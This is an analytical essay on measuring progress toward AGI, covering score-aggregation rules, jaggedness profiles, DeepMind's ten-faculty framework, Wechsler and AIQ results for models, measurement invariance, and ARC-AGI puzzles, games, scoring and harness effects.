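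Among the other three models in the comparison, all from 2025, the rule for combining scores can change which system is ahead. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%), but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%) and a lower harmonic mean (11% against 17%). One large difference between them is on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%.

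Even a small difference in one low score can change the harmonic mean substantially. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If Claude had also scored 1.0%, its harmonic mean would have been 12% instead of 17%. These low scores reflect the difficulty of the test rather than weakness at mathematics, since both models scored at least 87% on AIME 2025, a difficult competition for school students.

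*When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls this a problem of commensurability, meaning the scores need a common scale before anyone can sensibly combine them. The arithmetic mean has this problem too, but rules that emphasise the lowest score make it worse, because the hardest test can dominate the result.

### Does the weakest part limit the whole?

The stricter rules assume that a serious weakness holds back everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues support this idea by comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Their own use of an average fits poorly with this comparison, and they acknowledge the problem by giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has "amnesia". If that system had full marks in the other nine domains, its coherence score would be about 38%.

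Reynolds (2025) makes a similar objection to equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, but it is doubtful whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

Fourati also cites research showing that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that limits on working memory or processing speed can constrain reasoning and learning. The first finding is weak support, because abilities can rise and fall together without any of them limiting the rest. The second is more relevant, but it shows only that some weaknesses hold back some other abilities.

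GPT-5's profile is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. An engine that lacks an essential part won't run, but GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics, reading and writing with no memory storage. That gap would badly damage its work on a project lasting weeks, but would hardly affect its work on a calculus problem it could finish in one session.

The stricter rules give results that almost nobody would accept when applied to people. A profoundly deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then make their general intelligence score zero too. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that no one is equally good at everything.

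The same objection applies within domains. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's domain scores as geometric means of its scores on the separate skills, and auditory processing drops from 60% to about 1%. GPT-5 had full marks for transcribing speech and most of the marks for its voice. It had none for rhythm, musical judgment or distinguishing speech sounds, which together are worth only three of the domain's ten points. Fourati takes the drop as a sign that the original scores were inflated, but it seems more natural to conclude that the rule is too harsh, since a system that transcribes speech accurately can hear in any useful sense.

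Developers also use models' strengths to compensate for their weaknesses in practice. They give models long context windows, which hold a lot of text in working memory, so that the models can manage without long-term storage. They also add search tools to reduce made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Search tools can retrieve documents but do not replace learning from experience.

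These are good reasons to think compensation has limits, but they don't show that it always fails. People compensate too, with notebooks, calendars and calculators. Morris and colleagues point out that tools could substantially change the performance of both models and people, so the profile of a model on its own may differ from that of the whole system someone uses.

How far a strong ability can make up for a weak one depends on the task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Someone who is bad at remembering to do things later can often manage by planning carefully. But excellent spatial reasoning won't let someone drive if they haven't learned the routines of operating a car.

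Their statistical model treats these cases as the ends of one scale. For each ability that a test question requires, the model subtracts the level required from the level the system has. One parameter then determines whether the chance of success depends on the average of these margins, the smallest, or something in between.

Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their jobs, and used the answers as weights in a geometric mean of a system's ability scores. The result helps an employer choose which systems to try, but does not predict whether any of them will succeed, because the weights represent how important each ability is rather than the minimum level the job requires.

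A high score on one ability can't always make up for a low score on another. In an example from *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a legal research tool can't offset an untraceable citation by doing well on numerical questions. A fixed value of p can't impose such a requirement for one task and relax it for another. The weakest-part rule is therefore reasonable for tasks that can't be done without the weak ability, but there is no good case for applying it to intelligence as a whole.

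### Measuring unevenness separately

Morris and colleagues suggest measuring unevenness separately instead of building it into the total. For each task, they calculate a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average. They limit z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index.

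The worked example uses two benchmarks. On AIME 2025, human contestants averaged 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, giving it a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, giving it a z-score of −1.02. Its average z-score is 0.49 and its jaggedness index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, so the average rises to 1.38 and the index falls to 0.91. The newer model did better on both benchmarks, and its performance was less uneven because it improved more on the puzzles.

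With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. Morris and colleagues present the example as an illustration of the method rather than a finding about Gemini. The baselines also differ, since the mathematics contestants were much better at their task than a random sample of adults would be.

A model scores 0 on the index if it is equally far above or below people at everything. A uniformly incompetent model would therefore also score 0, so the index has to accompany a measure of how capable the model is. Morris and colleagues think of AGI as a floor under a system's abilities, with spikes rising above it. They also expect spikes in the right places could transform some industries long before the floor reaches human level, which neither a minimum nor an average would reveal.

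A full profile avoids most of these problems, but each score in it is also an average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the total score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Gains on some questions masked losses on others, and the same can happen within a single domain of a cognitive profile.

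## Comparing models with samples of people

A percentile shows where a model falls in the distribution of human scores, so it depends on which people took the test. If different groups take different tests, as in the example from Morris and colleagues, a model could look worse at one ability than at another only because the people who took that test were better at it. To avoid this problem, Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 that one large sample of adults should take tests of every ability. Another team at Google tried to avoid it by giving models an established intelligence test, for which psychologists already had scores from a large sample of people.

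### From levels of AGI to a cognitive profile

DeepMind's proposal builds on its 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, whose performance scale has five levels above "no AI". An Emerging system is at least equal to an unskilled person, and a Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Expert systems reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults, Virtuoso systems reach the 99th, and Superhuman systems outperform everyone. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the paper rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI. It listed no public system as Competent AGI, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. These ratings are now three years old, and the paper supplied no set of tests for updating them.

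*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tests could work. It draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide cognition into ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
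| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills through experience or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
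| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that require several of the other eight faculties to work together. The list overlaps with the domains that Hendrycks and colleagues took from CHC theory, but their battery has no separate domains for attention, metacognition or social cognition. Theory of mind accounts for only 2 of its 100 points. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would report it separately, so a low speed score like GPT-5's would not count as a weak faculty.

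Their evaluation has three stages:

1. Researchers test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that they cannot leak into training data. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults takes the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Everyone in the sample has at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
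3. For each faculty, researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

A faculty score could be a simple average of the task results, or it could come from item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability together with each question's difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want margins of error in either case, partly because a model can give very different answers when it attempts the same task twice.

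### What the percentiles would mean

The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median in at least one faculty, which Burnell and colleagues consider a significant weakness that would probably cause trouble in some real situations. The second scores above the median in all ten faculties and would probably do well in many situations. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine the third system further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

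Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities do correlate, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, the proportion would be one in 11. The other ten people in every 11 would fall below the median in at least one faculty, the same kind of profile as the system with a "significant" weakness. With the same correlations and normally distributed scores, about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. How far a system falls below the median is therefore more informative than whether it falls below it.

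*Levels of AGI* also uses the 50th and 99th percentiles, as its thresholds for Competent and Virtuoso systems, but it compares systems with skilled adults rather than adults who finished secondary school. A system could beat the median secondary school graduate at legal or medical problems and still be much worse than an ordinary lawyer or doctor.

The caption to the paper's illustration requires the strongest system to beat the best score in the sample, not just reach the 99th percentile. According to a footnote, the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The 99th percentile has a milder form of the same problem, because in a sample of 500 people it depends on about five top scorers for each faculty.

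### A contest for the missing tests

Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. To fill these gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, in the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*. The contest covered those four areas and executive functions. The two best entries in each category would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a benchmark and try it on leading models.

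One winner in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a collection of simple games that change partway through. Its co-designer zxsimon describes two sets of games in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal shifts during play. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this a "critical mistake" but kept building. In the battle games, the player must learn by trial which creatures beat which. The open model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13. The pattern then reversed, and the model did not adapt.

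These failures resemble the poor planning and inflexibility seen in people, and the rules are simple, so it is less likely that the models just misunderstood them. But only five people tested Turn Bench. All five found the battle games easy, which suggests a gap between people and the weaker models but doesn't show what percentile any model would fall in.

Metacognition poses a different problem, because a model's stated confidence may be unrelated to how it acts. zxsimon considered inferring confidence from bets instead. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4 and declining to answer costs nothing. A player maximising expected winnings should answer only when more than 80% confident, so varying the stakes reveals how confident the player is. The inference works only if the model is trying to maximise its winnings and is neutral about risk.

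The contest results came out on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion column on nocode.tech, reports that one of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The column also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. That would raise doubts about the judging, but a benchmark can work even if AI wrote its description, and the column gives no evidence on whether this one does.

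*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) also includes a task developed during the contest, in which models make decisions under explicit payoffs. Its five other tasks cover the same five faculties as the contest and have 60 to 116 questions each. Its designers registered their plans for these five tasks in advance. Every question comes with further questions about the model's own performance.

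As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the profile that Burnell and colleagues proposed, which would compare a real model with a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes tests of metacognition, which it divides into three functions. One task tests whether a model that solved a problem can identify which of the given conditions the solution required.

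Prunty and colleagues estimated the ability profiles of real systems across eight groups of abilities. The two Gemini 3 models ranked highest overall. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in most systems, while action planning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when hidden) were among the weakest. But the estimates are based on how demanding the test questions were, not on how a sample of people scored, so they cannot be converted into human percentiles.

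DeepMind's next public benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, had a narrower purpose. It launched in November 2026 with 544 simple, everyday questions to test whether models answer correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is relevant to the variation between attempts that worries Burnell and colleagues, but the exam does not measure the separate faculties.

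### Models on the Wechsler scale

The most direct evidence of where models fall in human percentiles comes from Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They used the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, published in 2008, which many clinicians regard as the standard intelligence test for adults. They turned its questions into text or picture prompts, gave them to six models from around 2024, and had trained clinical psychologists mark the answers. They left out the tests that require drawing or handling objects, so there are no results for processing speed.

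The scale groups its tests into indexes with a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The table shows each model's index scores, with human percentiles in brackets.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (below 0.1) |
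| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 52 (below 0.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |

Most of the models were better than nearly everyone at tasks with words and numbers, and worse than nearly everyone at tasks with pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did reach the 50th percentile on a picture test about balancing weights, but like all the others it scored at the very bottom on finding the missing part of a picture.

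These scores could not be used to track later progress, because several were already at the top or bottom of the scale. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 new questions in nine tests modelled on the Wechsler ones. The number strings in its memory tests have up to 1,600 items, compared with a maximum of eight or nine in the Wechsler tests.

Two of the tests contain the same algebra, one in words and the other in pictures. In a simple problem, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses on a scale, and the task is to work out what would balance a single triangle. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on these two tests and the other two picture tests for six Gemini models, in order of release.

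| Model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing patterns | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

On the five tests not shown, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 99% and 100%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the tests and questions, the researchers estimate that its odds of a correct answer were 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a 98% chance.

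Galatzer-Levy and colleagues stress that this progress has been uneven. They see a bias towards language in how the models work, and suggest that scaling up current methods may not be enough to remove it. The earlier Gemini models fit that account, since 1.5 Pro scored 33 points higher on algebra presented in words than on the same algebra in pictures. But the gap shrank to less than 3 points in 3.0 Flash and disappeared in 3.1 Pro. Scores for finding missing parts hardly improved at first, then rose by 27 points between 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. If the models' design were the limit, these weaknesses should not have shrunk so quickly, so the later results are better evidence that progress was delayed than that it was blocked.

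The AIQ results also have no human percentiles, because the researchers scaled the benchmark against models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the missing part in 80% of the pictures, but there is no human baseline to judge that score against. The Wechsler results do include percentiles, but for models that are now more than two years old.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Even an up-to-date human percentile would be hard to interpret. In the Wechsler digit span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory. A model receives the digits in its prompt, where they remain while it answers. Every model in the study got the top score, but may have shown only that it could copy accurately. GPT-5, a later and more capable model, earned only 4 of the 10 points for working memory in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also tests memory for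 sounds, images and video.

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if the same relationship between ability and score holds in both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists check for it carefully when they use a test on a new human population, and that nobody can assume it holds for language models. Any comparison between groups needs it for construct validity, because without it the same score could represent different amounts of the ability, or a different ability altogether.

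The factor model makes the condition exact. A test-taker's score is

score = τ + λθ + ε

where θ is the person's level of the ability, λ is the test's loading on it, τ is the score expected at an average level, and ε is whatever else affects the result. Suppose that for people τ is 10 and λ is 2, with θ measured in standard deviations. A score of 18 then means an ability four standard deviations above average. If leaving the digits in view adds 8 points for every model, τ is 18 for models, and the same score means only average ability. The loadings are still equal, a weaker property called metric invariance. Researchers could use the test to compare one model with another, but they could not place a model on the human distribution.

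In practice the parameters are unknown, so researchers estimate them once from people's answers and once from models' answers. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for tests developed specifically for AI, explains that a statistically significant difference between the two sets of estimates is grounds for rejecting strong invariance.

The clearest failures come from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three language models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-factor pattern that justifies using the questionnaire with people. The answers still sometimes scored well on a standard check of whether they were consistent with one another, so that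 check alone would have missed the problem.

Ability tests are less vulnerable than questionnaires, but they show some signs of the same problem. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tried to make their vocabulary test harder by using rarer words, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. This is only weak evidence, since the models scored at least 96%, which left little room for a difference between the two. The test's format also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 96% on this multiple-choice test but scored at the 9th percentile on the Wechsler vocabulary test, which asks for definitions.

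*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming a result after the observed behaviour unless researchers have shown that the test is equivalent in people and models. By that rule, the models' 150s should count as scores for recalling and manipulating strings in a prompt, not for working memory. The paper also advises against reusing standard human test questions word for word, since a model may have seen them in training.

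### What a system achieves and how it does so

Burnell and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by measuring what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. For example, they define memory without the human distinction between short-term and long-term stores. They count a system as having a good memory if it can keep track of information as well as a person can.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* against inferring similar mechanisms from similar results, which they call the ascription fallacy. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained on over ten million human decisions from psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that, on a standard learning task, other language models could fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur after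 only looking up information about the task. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that Centaur thinks as people do.

The criticism is strong against Centaur as a theory of human thought, but it applies less to DeepMind's framework, because AGI in the sense of matching human ability does not require human mechanisms. The framework does, however, assume that a percentile based on a few reasoning tasks describes a system's reasoning in general, including on tasks that nobody tested. In people, a century of correlations supports that inference. A system that works differently might do well on all the chosen tasks and badly on others that people find equally easy, so researchers have to establish the inference again for machines.

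Models' scores correlate with one another, which offers some support, although the pattern weakened when reasoning models arrived. Prunty and colleagues also found much the same order of strengths and weaknesses in every system. But newer models usually have more computing power and better training, which could raise many scores at once even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. And if every system has the same strengths in the same order, the scores cannot show whether abilities such as planning and object permanence are separate in machines.

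A better study would give many models several tests of each faculty and compare models of similar overall strength. If the human map of faculties applies to models, scores on two attention tests should correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a test of social cognition. The results should also hold when researchers reword the questions. zxsimon suggests trying a range of prompts because a low score may reflect a badly chosen prompt or a model that is not performing at its best.

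Researchers can also check whether people and models give the same pattern of answers to the same questions. *CogGym* (2026) does this with 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning and 50 language models. On text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in human responses, compared with 93% when the researchers predicted one half of the people's responses from the other half's. The figures were 58% and 95% for images, and 43% and 92% for video. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but the improvement was much slower than in mathematics and coding. A model may depart from human answers by being more accurate, so poor agreement does not imply low ability. However, when agreement is poor, a percentile calculated from such tasks can hide large differences in which questions a model gets right.

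The most relevant evidence for judging the distance to AGI is how well test scores predict practical performance. Decades of research connect people's test scores with their success at work, but zxsimon observes that little comparable research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that the link between each faculty and practical performance still needs empirical work. If low scores for executive functions reliably predicted which systems would fail at long projects, the scores would be useful even if those systems planned in a way no person does.

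## Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

In October 2025, GPT-5 lost three of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, two on working out rules from examples and one on adapting when a rule changes. The best-controlled evidence on whether later models have these abilities comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that use puzzles and games new to the test-taker. The strongest models' scores on the two most recent versions have risen from almost zero to almost full marks, although the size of the increase on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness.

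### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet based ARC-AGI on an argument from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat a person who has played a few hundred, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

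A test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems has to control for what the test-taker already knows. ARC-AGI tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things act with a purpose. The designers avoid words, numerals and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go".

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use pairs of coloured grids, one from before a transformation and one from after. The solver has to work out the rule from a few pairs and apply it to a new grid.

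An invented example shows the kind of reasoning ARC-AGI-2 requires. Each "before" grid has a row of small coloured shapes along the top and several grey shapes below. In the "after" grid, the grey shapes are coloured. The solver has to notice that a grey shape with two holes always takes the colour of the top-row shape with two holes, whatever its size or position. The top row of the new grid uses different colours, so a solver who learned only that two holes mean red will get it wrong.

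According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper for the third version of its ARC-AGI benchmark, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 task. More than 400 people without special training tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks to make sure they were solvable.

Language models improved very slowly on ARC-AGI-1 at first, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was much harder, and o3 scored 3% on it, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025).

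By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Part of this gain probably comes from practice. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, and the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, so the model had almost certainly seen plenty of ARC material in training. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. On Chollet's definition, a system that has practised this much is no longer acquiring a new skill when it takes the test. ARC Prize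 believes such training has helped models but does not know by how much.

Very small systems have also done surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the foundation's 2026 competition. This is more than ten times o3's score, although the two systems may not have answered the same questions. Nobody would call such a small model generally intelligent, so a good score on ARC-AGI-2 can't establish generality by itself. A good score is better evidence when it comes from a model built for many other purposes.

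### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

In the game cd82, for instance, the player sees a container, some paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container, and another dips it in the paint. Neither action is useful until the player realises that the pattern is a target to copy. The player must then work out that the container's direction controls where the paint ends up, turn it the right way and dip it. Later levels of ARC-AGI-3 games combine what the player learned in earlier ones with new mechanics.

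The launch paper divides this process into exploring, modelling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the moves. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle mainly tests modelling, because it provides the examples and the goal is always to complete the new grid.

The designers took precautions against luck and memorisation. They rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy opening levels. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition, and these private games are harder and have mostly different mechanics. Developers can still train models on many similar games, and ARC Prize cannot inspect the training data.

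### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The score measures how many moves a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level l that the system completes, the score is

S_l = (h_l / a_l)²

where h_l is the human baseline for that level and a_l is the number of moves the system made. A level it doesn't complete scores zero.

Suppose the baseline for the fourth level of a game is 20 moves and a model takes 30. The model's score for the level is the square of 20/30, or 44%. Without the squaring, it would be 67%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system needing twice the human number of moves gets only 25% of the credit. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of moves, when completing the level would earn 4%.

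Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the fifth. If the model in the example matched the baseline on the first three levels and failed the fifth, its score for the game would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.444)/15, or about 52%. A system can earn up to 115% for a level by beating the baseline, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

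Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two of the ten finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. The human baseline for each level is the median among the players who completed it, so the baseline for a difficult level may be based on only two or three people.

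A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester would have scored 48%. Unfinished levels lower the average, and so does the squaring, because the cap keeps people from making up for slow levels with very fast ones.

The formula also leaves out computation. A model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The number of moves is a sensible measure of how much experience a system needs to learn, but a system that learns from little experience can still be very inefficient in its use of computation and money.

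### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. The table shows later results on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. "Standard" results use ARC Prize's harness, which is the same for every company, and "adapted" results use a harness with the memory features offered by the model's developer.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Adapted |
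|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives the 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal, reporting the foundation's results of 4 December, gives 81.2%. On either figure, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapted one.

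At its highest reasoning setting in the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. The leading models either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to eventually win games but need many more moves than people. The squared penalty therefore matters less than its designers expected, and differences between these models mostly reflect how many games they understand.

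A model can do well on the puzzles and still do badly on the games. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The foundation's list doesn't give the harness for each result, so memory may explain part of the difference. Even so, many more current models seem able to infer a rule from prepared examples than to find the evidence for one.

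### What the adapted harness changed

OpenAI began investigating in July 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI traced much of the problem to what the standard harness did after each move:

1. The model received the current grid, reasoned privately and chose a move.
2. The harness passed the move to the game and discarded the private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.
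3. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

Each grid has 4,096 cells, so about 40 grids fill that space. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI's version kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. It also had the model summarise the conversation when it grew too long and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

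ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with an adapted harness that had the same two features. The results at different levels of reasoning effort help explain why the harness worked.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

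Constantin (2026) observed in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did far better with no reasoning in the adapted harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. If the lowest setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mainly from better handling of the game's history. In the standard harness, a little reasoning was also worse than none. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. In both cases, memory rather than reasoning effort seems to have limited the model's performance.

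### Whether the harness belongs to the system

ARC Prize argues that its standard harness makes comparisons between companies fair, because every model gets the same information in the same form. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should not need special help with a new task, and should be able to solve the games using notes it chooses to write.

Some good evidence supports the second argument. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games, so a high score partly measures what the designers understood.

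OpenAI's adapted harness is different because its two features contain no strategy for the games. The company uses the same features in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and trains its models to work with them. Removing them also makes the comparison with people less fair. The human testers could remember why they had made their last move, and they would probably also have played badly if they had forgotten after every turn.

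Google DeepMind's cognitive framework supports testing the whole system, since Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes rather than how. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether a memory is stored in the model's weights or in the software around it. Testing the whole system also makes sense for anyone who wants to know what AI can do or what risks it poses, because that is the system people will use.

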